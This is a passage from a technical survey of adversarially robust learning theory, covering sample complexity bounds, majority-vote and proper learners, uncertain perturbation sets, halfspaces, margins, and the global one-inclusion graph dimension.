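Voting over all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of them works. The share of selected classifiers that vote +1 must be close to the share among the classifiers from all subsets. This must hold at every input simultaneously, because an adversary searches the whole perturbation set for a bad input. Order v* classifiers are enough, by uniform convergence with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. Montasser's learner makes order v* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM in total.

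So v* now affects the number of training runs rather than the number of examples. It is 784 for halfspaces in 784 dimensions, but it can be over two million for a class with v = 20. Learners can do these runs in parallel, unlike boosting rounds, which each depend on the previous one.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed that ordinary learning needs only three calls. Montasser proves that no fixed number of calls is enough for robust learning of every class if the learner can access H only through the classifiers that RERM returns. For every v and every sample size m, there is a collection of classes with VC dimension v and v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 such that, for any learner making at most v* − 1 calls, some class in the collection and some realizable distribution give the learner's output robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the returned classifiers.

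The case v = 1 shows how this works. Here v* is 3, so the learner gets two calls. Whichever two classifiers RERM returns, the construction contains a pair of inputs, p and q, with these labels:

| Classifier | Label of p | Label of q |
|---|---|---|
| First returned classifier | −1 | −1 |
| Second returned classifier | +1 | +1 |
| Every other classifier in the class | +1 | −1 |

The robust classifier is almost certainly not one of the two returned, so the correct labels are +1 for p and −1 for q. The learner could have told p from q with a third classifier, but neither of the two returned separates them, and the construction randomly permutes the inputs to hide which is which. The adversary can move a positive example to p and a negative one to q. However the learner labels p and q, it is wrong in half of the equally likely cases.

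More data does not help because the construction has many separate copies of these inputs, each with its own permutation, and a new example almost always comes from a copy the learner has not seen. The class must also be large enough that the sample leaves too many candidates for the robust classifier. With v = 1 and m = 10, the class has 3,000¹¹ members, or about 10³⁸.

This limits what a learner can find out about H through RERM, but it is not a limit on the sample complexity, because a learner that knows H can work out every classifier without calling RERM.

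Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying the same kind of vote with adversarial training in place of RERM. Continued adversarial training can lower robust error on the training data while raising it on new data, and they ask whether voting would reduce this effect. The theorem does not answer this question, because the realizable proof requires every classifier to be robustly correct on its own training examples, and adversarial training does not guarantee that.

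### What the learner must know about the perturbation sets

The number of examples does not depend on U, but the learner needs some access to the perturbation sets to carry out RERM. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) asked how much access is enough if the learner also has a non-robust learning algorithm for H.

If the learner can list every perturbation of every training example, it can build a substitute for RERM by boosting the ordinary algorithm on the full list until a vote labels all the perturbations correctly. With m training examples and at most k perturbations of each, the complete robust learner makes on the order of (log m + log k)² calls to the ordinary algorithm, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on k. Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on log k is unavoidable in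 the number of calls. For 1,000 sentences with 6²⁰ possible word substitutions each, (log m + log k)² is about 3,800, using base-2 logarithms. The full list would be too long to store in this case, so they describe a version that only samples from it.

An attack oracle gives less access. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier labels every perturbation of the example correctly or returns one that the classifier mislabels. A learner with an ordinary ERM algorithm and this oracle may need k oracle calls even if v is 1.

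The dependence on k disappears if H has an online learner that makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples that some member of H labels correctly. The robust learner gives the online learner each perturbation that the oracle finds, and after M corrections the oracle can find no more. About (2M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples and as many oracle calls are enough. For OR functions on d bits, M is d. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 152,000 examples and as many oracle calls.

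### When only a list of candidate families is available

A learner may know only that the true perturbation family is on some list, for example balls of an unknown radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) shows that it matters whether the families on the list can be ordered by size. If, of any two families, one always gives the larger perturbation sets, as with balls of different radii, then every class of finite VC dimension is learnable from examples alone in the realizable setting.

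The learner chooses the largest family under which some member of H has no robust errors on the sample. The true family always meets this condition, so the chosen family is at least as large, and robustness under the chosen family implies robustness under the true one. Lechner and colleagues adapt the compression argument from 2019 and get a bound of order v·2^v·log(1/δ)/ε.

Binomial bagging improves this to the ordinary rate, using a step that is not in these papers. The leave-one-out proof requires only that each classifier in the vote belongs to H and is robustly correct on its own training examples under the true family. The learner can ensure this without ever finding out the true family, by choosing each classifier for the largest family that fits its subset.

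Without realizability, even an ordered list of two families can make learning impossible. Suppose the input 0 has label +1 and probability 0.6, and the input 1 has label −1 and probability 0.4. H consists of thresholds that label everything to their left +1, and the radius is either 0 or 1.

- At radius 0, a threshold between the two inputs has no errors, and any classifier that mislabels either input has a risk of at least 0.4.
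- At radius 1, each input can become the other. A classifier that labels both correctly is now robustly wrong on both, with a risk of 1, but labelling everything +1 has a risk of only 0.4.

The examples look the same in both cases, so the risk of every learner's output is at least 0.4 above the best risk for one of the two radii. An attack oracle for the true family solves this problem. Using it, Lechner and colleagues extend their result for ordered lists to the agnostic setting, for every class of finite VC dimension.

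If neither family on the list contains the other, learning from examples alone can fail in the realizable setting too. Suppose the inputs −3 and 3 are equally likely, with labels +1 and −1. In the first family, the adversary can move −3 by up to 5 but cannot move 3, and in the second it is the reverse. A threshold at 2.5 has zero robust risk under the first family, and one at −2.5 has zero robust risk under the second. But the adversary can reach 0 from −3 under the first family and from 3 under the second, so any classifier, including a majority vote, has robust risk at least 1/2 under one of them, whichever label it gives 0.

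One call to an attack oracle would reveal the true family in this example. More generally, Lechner and colleagues show that an oracle is enough in the realizable setting when the list combines finitely many ordered lists, such as balls of unknown radius in one of several norms. An oracle is not enough for every list, however. If the adversary can move −3 by up to a and 3 by up to b, and the learner knows neither a nor b, the robust thresholds may lie in an arbitrarily narrow range that no fixed number of calls is guaranteed to find.

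Another remedy is to let the classifier abstain. Lechner and colleagues count an abstention as an error on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. The learner can then train one classifier for each ordered list and predict only where all the classifiers agree. In the example, it abstains between −2.5 and 2.5. These abstentions don't count as errors under either family because no unaltered input lies there.

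## All linear classifiers under arbitrary regions: when a single classifier is enough

The proof that proper learners fail on linear classifiers requires every boundary to pass within a distance W of the origin. If we drop this bound and allow all halfspaces and the two constant classifiers, RERM can still fail under badly chosen regions, but in the realizable setting some proper learner succeeds under every perturbation family. This is because a majority vote of halfspaces is always close, in a specific sense, to a single halfspace.

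### The projection number

Suppose a finite collection of classifiers from H, possibly with repetitions, votes on the label of each point. The projection number p of H is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for every such collection, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/p of the voters dissent. If no number has this property, p is infinite. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) used the projection number in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* to study when proper learners can match the best rate in ordinary learning.

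For thresholds on a line that all label their right side +1, p is 2, because their majority vote is itself a threshold, the median one. For lines in the plane, p is at least 4. Suppose the three corners of a triangle are labelled +1 and its centre −1. No line fits all four labels, but for each point, some line gets only that point wrong. The majority vote of these four lines therefore gives all four labels correctly, with only a quarter of the lines wrong at each point. If p were 3, a single line would have to fit all four labels, which is impossible.

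### Why the number is finite for halfspaces

Bousquet and colleagues show that p is exactly d + 2 for halfspaces in d dimensions. The lower bound uses the same example with a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle. The upper bound follows from a convexity argument.

1. Let any halfspaces vote, and keep only the points where fewer than 1/(d + 2) of them dissent. Call a point positive or negative according to the majority.
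2. Suppose the convex hulls of the positive and the negative points overlap. Then we can choose at most d + 2 of the points, some positive and some negative, whose hulls already overlap.
3. Fewer than 1/(d + 2) of the voters are in the minority at each chosen point, so at least one voter agrees with the majority at all of them. But no halfspace can separate two groups whose hulls overlap.
4. The hulls are therefore disjoint, and a hyperplane between them gives the required halfspace.

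The second step is a variant of Carathéodory's theorem from *Convex Set Disjointness, Distributed Learning of Halfspaces, and LP Feasibility* (Braverman, Kol and colleagues, 2019). Suppose a point in both hulls is a weighted average of some positive points and also of some negative ones, with more than d + 2 points in total. There are then more weights than the d + 2 equations that keep the two averages equal and the totals fixed, so we can shift the weights until one of them reaches zero and drop that point. Repeating this leaves at most d + 2 points. In the plane, four points are enough, such as the endpoints of two crossing segments, or the corners of a triangle and a point inside it.

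Kane, Livni and colleagues had earlier obtained the weaker value 2d + 2 for a closely related quantity in *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017). They were studying how two parties, each holding part of a dataset, can agree on a classifier while exchanging few examples.

### From a vote to a single classifier

Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if p is finite, a proper learner succeeds in the realizable setting under every perturbation family, with on the order of

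(p·v·log p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The learner forms the binomial-bagging vote and then replaces it with a member of H that agrees with it wherever fewer than a share 1/p dissent.

The proof extends the leave-one-out bound for majority votes. If the single classifier mislabels a perturbation of a left-out example, at least 1/p of the classifiers trained without that example must mislabel the same perturbation. For a majority vote, the fraction was 1/2. The same counting argument works with the smaller fraction, but the bound on errors rises to order p·v·log p. For lines in the plane, the bound is 444 errors, compared with 108 for the majority vote.

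To get a high-probability guarantee, the learner produces many single classifiers from different portions of the sample, picks about log(1/δ) of them at random, and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out data. It can't take a further majority vote because the result might lie outside H.

In the circle example with the sample 3, 4, 5, 5, a single classifier can do worse than the majority vote. The line for inputs 4 and 6 received 6 of the 16 votes. Since this is more than a quarter, the line agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a quarter of the votes dissent, so the learner may return it. That line is robustly wrong at inputs 4 and 6, which make up half of the data, whereas the majority vote was robustly right at every input.

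For halfspaces, v is d + 1 and p is d + 2. Together, the two papers therefore imply that a proper learner of all halfspaces needs at most on the order of (d² log d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting, whatever the regions are. Neither paper gives this bound alone.

### Some ways of breaking ties still fail

RERM in general has no such guarantee, because when several classifiers tie for the lowest robust risk on the sample, it can still choose a bad one. This can happen on regions like those in the sphere construction of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. With 100m equally likely inputs and a piece of the sphere for every non-empty subset of them, the classifier RERM outputs after m examples can have a robust risk of at least 99%, although the constant −1 classifier has zero robust risk.

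If every region is closed and bounded, we can avoid the problem by breaking ties as the support vector machine (SVM) does, choosing the separating halfspace with the largest margin. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the SVM learns halfspaces at the ordinary realizable rate, settling a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. A robust version takes the hull of all positive regions in the sample and the hull of all negative ones, and places the boundary halfway between the two hulls' closest points. If all labels in the sample are the same, it returns the constant classifier with that label. The following guarantee adapts the analysis of the ordinary SVM and is not in these papers.

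If one hull slides straight across the gap until it touches the other, the two meet within a hyperplane, which has d − 1 dimensions. By the result of Braverman and colleagues, d + 1 points are therefore enough to determine the gap. Each point lies in the region of some training example, so at most d + 1 examples determine the halfspace, and removing any other example leaves it unchanged.

If we leave out one of m + 1 examples at a time, the learner returns the same halfspace as it does on all m + 1, unless the omitted example is one of those d + 1. That halfspace is robustly right on the omitted example. The expected robust risk after m examples is therefore at most (d + 1)/(m + 1). For lines in the plane, this bound is 1% after 299 examples.

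For a bound with high probability, split the sample into 2(d + 1) equal blocks. Some d + 1 of the blocks contain all the examples that determine the halfspace, so the other half of the sample acts as a fresh test, which the halfspace passes without error. There are at most 4^(d+1) ways to choose the blocks, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most

(2/m)·((d + 1)·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

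This is the ordinary realizable rate, and a single halfspace achieves it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, learning lines in the plane takes about 1,400 examples. The more general bound of order d² log d is still useful for open or unbounded regions, where the two hulls may be disjoint with no gap between them.

### Why the distance bound changes the answer

W-bounded linear classifiers have an infinite projection number. Suppose W = 1 and 31 points are evenly spaced, about 11.6 degrees apart, on the circle of radius 1.02. For each point, there is a classifier whose boundary touches the unit circle in that point's direction and whose outer side is labeled +1. The boundary cuts off an arc of the larger circle that extends about 11.4 degrees to either side of the point, so the classifier labels only that one of the 31 points +1.

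At each point, 30 of these 31 lines give the label −1 and one gives +1, so the majority label is −1 at every point. But every line within distance 1 of the origin cuts off an arc of at least 22.7 degrees and so labels at least one of the points +1. No such line matches the majority label at all 31 points, so p is at least 31. Circles closer to the unit circle have room for more points, so p has no finite value. In higher dimensions, disjoint caps on a sphere give the same result.

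We can also see the difference in the space of weights and offsets, which has d + 1 dimensions. The halfspaces that are robustly correct on an example form a convex set in this space. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 2 examples in a finite sample share a robustly correct halfspace, then some halfspace is robustly correct on the whole sample.

The hidden-set argument against proper learners requires a set of 3m inputs such that every subset of 2m has a robustly correct classifier but the full set does not. For the class of all halfspaces, Helly's theorem rules this out when 2m is at least d + 2. With the bound W, the theorem no longer rules it out, because the bounded classifiers do not form a convex set. For example, suppose three lines touch the unit circle in directions 120 degrees apart, all with weight vectors of length 1. Their average has zero weights and an offset of 1, so it labels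 everything −1, and the bounded class contains no such classifier.

The bound makes proper learning harder even without an adversary. Suppose one of the 31 points never occurs and the other 30 are equally likely, with label −1. A proper learner of bounded lines has to label some point +1, so to avoid errors it must find the missing one, and seeing the other 30 takes about 120 draws on average. Bousquet and colleagues prove that if a class has arbitrarily large sets of this kind, proper learners need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε examples for arbitrarily small values of ε. The bound therefore adds a logarithmic factor to the number of examples proper learners need in ordinary learning, but it makes proper learning impossible under arbitrary regions.

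### Distant boundaries matter more than constants

Without the bound, the class also includes halfspaces with distant boundaries and the two constant classifiers. Adding only the constants to the bounded class would not help, for the same reason as with the bit-string classes, although these papers do not make this argument. To see why, we can add an example with label +1 whose region is a single point far to the east. We then confine the pieces of the circle construction to a short arc on the east side and put the rest of the circle in the region of every negative input. The tangent lines for these pieces all label the distant point +1. If the new example makes up half of the data, neither constant is good enough, and the learner must again guess the hidden inputs.

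Halfspaces with distant boundaries are enough without the constant classifiers, although p is then no longer d + 2 in three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, let six halfspaces each label the points beyond one face of a cube +1. Six rays run from the centre of the cube through the middle of each face. At most one of the six halfspaces labels any given point on these rays +1, so the majority labels all the rays −1. But every non-constant halfspace labels part of some ray +1, so p is at least 6 rather than 5. In general, p is 2d for d ≥ 3. This is finite, so the guarantee of Hanneke and Shaeiri still applies.

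### What remains open without realizability

The corollary covers only the realizable setting, but its method gives a weaker result when no halfspace is perfect. The single classifier errs on a left-out example only if at least a share 1/p of the voters do. By the agnostic leave-one-out argument, its expected robust risk is therefore at most p times the best robust risk, plus a term that goes to zero as the sample grows. For lines in the plane, if the best robust risk is 1%, this guarantees a robust risk of only about 4% in expectation, given enough data. These results do not determine whether a proper learner of all halfspaces can always achieve robust risk within ε of the best.

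The table compares the two classes in the realizable setting, for the worst perturbation family in two or more dimensions.

| Class | RERM with any tie-breaking | Best proper learner | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces within W of the origin | No number of examples is enough | No number of examples is enough | Order (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| All halfspaces and both constants | No number of examples is enough | Order (d + log(1/δ))/ε for closed, bounded regions; at most order (d² log d + log(1/δ))/ε for any regions | Order (d + log(1/δ))/ε |

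## Perturbation sets that make learning easier

Majority votes show that no perturbation family raises the worst-case data requirement above the ordinary rate by more than a constant factor. Some families require much less data, and a class that is impossible to learn in the ordinary sense can become easy to learn when the adversary is strong enough.

### An adversary who can replace any input by any other

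Let H contain every classifier on an infinite input space. H shatters every finite set, so v is infinite and ordinary learning is impossible. Let U(x) be the whole input space for every x, as Montasser and colleagues did in a 2019 example. A classifier that uses both labels is robustly wrong on every example, because the adversary can always find a point with the wrong label. Only the two constant classifiers can be robustly right on any example. In the realizable setting, one of them has zero robust risk, so all examples have the same label and one example is enough to identify the right classifier.

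If neither constant classifier is perfect, the learner only needs to find the more common label, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples, however many classifiers H contains.

The coin-flip argument against infinite VC dimension assigns random labels to shattered points, and it fails here as soon as two of those labels differ. A finite VC dimension is therefore not necessary for robust learning under some perturbation families, although it is sufficient under all of them.

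Weaker adversaries can have a similar effect. Suppose the input space is divided into c cells and the adversary can move an input anywhere within its own cell. A classifier can be robustly right in a cell only if it is constant there, so the learner has at most c labels to find. Even if H contains every classifier, the adversarial VC dimension is exactly c. The papers don't include this calculation. For example, the class of all classifiers on images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels has a VC dimension of about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, the number of such images. If the adversary can swap an image for any other with the same average brightness, rounded to a whole grey level, the adversarial VC dimension is 256.

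*Adversarially Robust Learning* gives a more natural example. The inputs have infinitely many features, H consists of the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary can set all but d of the features to any values. As in the theorem on balls, only classifiers that ignore the corruptible features can be robust, so the learner can discard those features and learn a linear classifier on the other d. This takes on the order of d examples for fixed ε and δ, even though v is infinite.

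In all these cases, learning is easier because the learner only has to match a classifier with higher robust risk. In the brightness example, the best robust risk would be high because average brightness is a weak predictor of which digit an image shows. The learner would quickly come close to that risk, but its classifier would still be poor.

As the perturbation sets grow, a proper learner can need more data and then less. The bit-string class is easy to learn without an adversary, but no proper learner can robustly learn it when the perturbation sets are balls. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, every classifier in the class has a robust risk of 1, so a proper learner can return any of them without any data.

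### How a margin reduces the number of examples

The simplest way to measure the difficulty of a pair (H, U) is to count how many perturbation sets H can label in every combination, giving each whole set a single label. Montasser and colleagues point out that for linear classifiers and Euclidean balls of radius γ, this count is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ.

*Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) defines the fat-shattering dimension of a class of real-valued functions as the size of the largest set of points that can be given reference values such that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class is at least γ above or below each reference value as chosen. For a linear classifier with a weight vector a of length 1 and a boundary through the origin, the function is a·x, the signed distance of x from the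 boundary, so a value of at least γ puts the whole ball of radius γ around x on the positive side.

When the centres lie in the unit ball, a short calculation bounds the number of balls that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose they can do this for the balls around x₁, …, xₙ.

1. For any labels y₁, …, yₙ, some unit vector a satisfies yᵢ(a·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities shows that the vector y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ has length at least nγ.
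2. If we choose the labels by coin flips, the squared length of this vector is on average the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ, which is at most n.
3. So n²γ² ≤ n, and n is at most 1/γ².

Perpendicular unit vectors attain this bound if the space has enough dimensions. The count is therefore about the smaller of 1/γ² and d. Attias and Kontorovich prove a bound of the same order for linear functions with a bounded offset.

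In 784 dimensions, linear classifiers can label 784 points in every possible way when there is no adversary, but only 277 balls of radius 0.06 or 11 balls of radius 0.3.

These numbers determine how much data a learner needs for ordinary accuracy. In *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026) consider data on which some function in the class has a margin of at least γ. For a family of function classes that includes bounded linear functions, they show that the optimal number of examples is of order (f + log(1/δ))/ε, where f is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. For ε = 0.01, the leading term f/ε is 1,100 at a margin of 0.3 and 27,700 at a margin of 0.06.

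They also give an example in which the margin determines whether learning is possible. Each classifier has a centre and assigns +1 to points within distance r of it and −1 to points farther away than R. The data contain no points in between. If R is at least 3r, the class has VC dimension at most 1 in any metric space. If it shattered two points, some centre would be within r of both, so the points would be at most 2r apart. Another centre would be within r of one and more than 3r from the other, so the points would also be more than 2r apart, which is a contradiction. If R is less than 3r, the VC dimension is infinite in some metric spaces.

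These guarantees are all for ordinary error on new data. *Adversarially Robust Learning* notes that a margin is an assumption about the data, and a learner that uses it may make few errors on new inputs but many on their perturbations. We need a different count to find how much data is required for low robust error.

### Points that could belong to either label

Montasser and colleagues defined the robust shattering dimension for this purpose. Suppose each of the points z₁, …, zₙ lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs, one labelled +1 and the other labelled −1. H robustly shatters the points if, for every way of choosing a label for each zᵢ, some classifier in H is robustly right on all n inputs with the chosen labels. The robust shattering dimension is the largest number of points that H can robustly shatter. It is at most v, and it equals v when each perturbation set contains only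 the input itself.

A learner that has not seen the example for zᵢ cannot know how to label zᵢ. When a coin flip decides which of the two inputs occurs, the learner mislabels zᵢ half the time, and the adversary can move the input to zᵢ. Montasser and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound of order (n + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (n + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. These bounds apply to every learner, including majority votes.

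It also gives a short proof that a wide margin does not reduce the worst-case data requirement for robust error at the same radius, which Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri showed with other distributions. The following construction is not in the papers. Take a unit vector u and d − 1 more unit vectors e₁, …, e_(d−1), all perpendicular to each other. Let zᵢ = s·eᵢ for some s > 0, and let the two inputs be zᵢ + γu, with label +1, and zᵢ − γu, with label −1. Both balls of radius γ contain zᵢ. For given labels yᵢ, tilt the weight vector slightly away from u, to

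a = u + t(y₁e₁ + … + y_(d−1)e_(d−1)).

This classifier is robustly right on the chosen inputs if

γ + st > γ√(1 + (d − 1)t²).

When t is small enough, the left side exceeds γ by an amount proportional to t and the right side by an amount proportional to t², so the inequality holds. Linear classifiers therefore robustly shatter d − 1 points in the unit ball for any γ below 1.

At γ = 0.3 and d = 784, linear classifiers can produce every labeling of at most 11 whole balls, but they robustly shatter 783 points. The untilted classifier labels all the unaltered inputs correctly with a margin of 0.3, so the learner needs no data for ordinary accuracy here. For robust accuracy, it must know the direction of each tilt. The constants in the proof by Montasser and colleagues imply that about 2,400 examples are too few for ε = δ = 0.01.

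### No ball can take both labels, yet learning is impossible

The gap between the two counts can be infinite. In another example from Montasser and colleagues, H cannot label even one whole perturbation set in both ways, but no learner succeeds.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, in the pairs 0 and 2, 10 and 12, 20 and 22, and so on, and the perturbation radius is 1. The two intervals in each pair share only one point, such as 1 for the intervals around 0 and 2. Every classifier in H labels the left interval of each pair +1 and the right interval −1, except at the shared point, which may have either label. H contains a classifier for every combination of labels at the shared points. No interval can be entirely +1 under one classifier and entirely −1 under another, so the count of shattered whole perturbation sets is zero. But H robustly shatters all the shared points, so the robust shattering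 dimension is infinite.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and a hidden coin flip for each pair determines whether its left or its right input occurs. After 100 examples, a new example comes from an unseen pair with probability at least 90%, and the learner's label for that pair's shared point is wrong half the time. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 45%. With enough pairs, the same bound holds for any sample size. This doesn't contradict the results on majority votes, because H also shatters the shared points in the ordinary sense, which makes v infinite.

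### A graph of all possible datasets

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a finite robust shattering dimension is enough for learning. It was also unclear whether any dimension could determine which pairs of hypothesis class and perturbation sets are learnable, because Ben-David and others had found a statistical learning problem that no dimension of this general kind characterizes. *Adversarially Robust Learning* uses a graph to define a dimension that determines which pairs are robustly learnable.

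The idea extends the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. Its vertices are the labellings of n fixed inputs that H can produce, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one input. Suppose the learner knows all the labels except one. If both values of the missing label are possible, the two resulting labellings are joined by an edge, and the learner points that edge at the labelling it will predict. It errs on the left-out input exactly when the edge points away from the true labelling. Haussler and colleagues showed that the edges can be pointed so that at most v of them point away from any vertex, which gives an average leave-one-out error of at most v/n.

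For example, thresholds that label everything to their right +1 can label three inputs on a line in four ways: −−−, −−+, −++ and +++. These labellings form a chain with three edges. If every edge points right, at most one edge leaves each labelling, so the learner errs on at most one of the three left-out inputs.

An adversary breaks this method because the learner receives only a perturbed point z, so it cannot build the graph for the original input x. If it builds the graph for z instead, two perturbations of x may lead to different predictions.

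The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including every possible dataset. Each vertex is a set of n labelled examples on which some classifier in H has no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. A point z in the overlap labels the edge. A learner given the shared examples and z cannot determine which dataset is the true one, so the direction of the edge again represents its prediction.

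To classify z, the learner lists as candidates all labelled examples that could have produced z and that fit the training data. It predicts a label if some candidate with that label beats every candidate with the other label. The two labels can't both have such a candidate, because the edge between the two candidates points only one way.

The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. An example with several outgoing edges through different perturbations counts only once, because a single mislabelled perturbation causes a robust error. If every dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at most q, the learner's expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is at most q/n.

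Conversely, any learner yields directions for the edges, so no learner can do much better than one that uses the best set of directions. In the realizable setting, the graph learner with 2n − 1 examples has a worst-case expected robust risk at most four times the lowest any learner can achieve with n examples.

The dimension of the pair, dim(H, U), is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has this property: however we direct its edges, some dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. For larger n, we can direct the edges so that the learner's expected robust risk is at most 1/3, and boosting then lowers it to ε. A pair is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples is at least of order dim(H, U)/ε, and at most of order

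(dim(H, U)·log²(dim(H, U)/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The dimension is at most 1 in one of the examples above and infinite in another. If the adversary can replace any input by any other, all examples in a realizable dataset have the same label. Two such datasets that share an example therefore agree on every label, so the graph has no edges for n ≥ 2, and the dimension is at most 1. For the touching intervals, the 2ⁿ datasets that contain one example from each of n pairs form the corners of an n-dimensional cube with n·2^(n−1) edges. On average n/2 edges leave each corner, so some corner has an out-degree of at least n/2. This is true for every n, so the dimension is infinite.

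### Learners that look at U only around the training data

Unlike RERM and adversarial training, the graph learner uses the perturbation sets of inputs that are not in its sample. *Adversarially Robust Learning* calls a learner local if it has full access to H but has access to U only at the training inputs, and proves that local learners can fail where another learner needs no data.

The proof uses many groups of three points. In each group, every classifier in H labels the first point +1 and the last −1, but the middle point can have either label. A coin flip decides whether the middle point is in the perturbation set of the first point or the last. Only the first and last points appear in the data.

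A learner that is given U everywhere can label each middle point with the label of the input that can reach it, and so has zero robust risk without any examples. A local learner needs an example from a group to determine that label. With m examples and 3m groups, at least 2m groups remain unseen. In each unseen group, the learner mislabels the middle point with probability 1/2, and a mislabeled middle point causes a robust error on one of the group's two inputs. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 2m · 1/2 · 1/(6m) = 1/6, so for every local learner, some choice of the perturbation sets gives an expected robust risk at least this large.

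The 2019 boosting method is local, and so are the bagging methods of Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri, which use U only to run RERM on training examples. They achieve the ordinary rate whenever v is finite, but v is infinite in this construction. If we keep only 300 groups, v is 300. A local learner then has an expected robust risk of at least 1/6 after 100 examples for some perturbation family, while a learner that knows U needs no examples. So a learner can have the best guarantee that holds for every U and still use more data than necessary on a particular pair of hypothesis class and U.

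Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies an input by a vote over random points near it, is not local in this sense because it uses the perturbation set at prediction time.

### One conjecture settled, and the cost of a single pair

*Adversarially Robust Learning* conjectured that dim(H, U) is at most of order v for every perturbation family. The 2019 boosting proof had left an extra factor of v* in the bound. Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026. The conjecture also follows from Hanneke and Shaeiri's realizable rate, because learning any pair takes at least on the order of dim(H, U)/ε examples, while their learner needs only on the order of v/ε for fixed δ. The dimension of a pair can be far below v but can exceed it by at most a constant factor.

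The exact sample complexity of a single pair is still open. The known upper and lower bounds differ by a squared logarithm, and the dimension is awkward to compute because its definition involves every way of directing the edges. The 2022 paper proposed a simpler candidate, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset at least one edge through each of its n examples. Without an adversary, this number equals v. For fixed ε and δ, it is conjectured to determine the sample complexity of every pair up to constant factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as an open problem in September 2026.

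Another conjecture from 2022, that the robust shattering dimension can stay bounded while dim(H, U) grows without limit, also appears to be open. Robustly shattered points always produce a cube in the graph, as the touching intervals do, but a finite graph can have an edge through every example of every dataset without containing a large cube. In ordinary learning with many labels, similar structures make some classes unlearnable even though a dimension that counts only cubes is small. The conjecture is that the same happens with two labels and an adversary.
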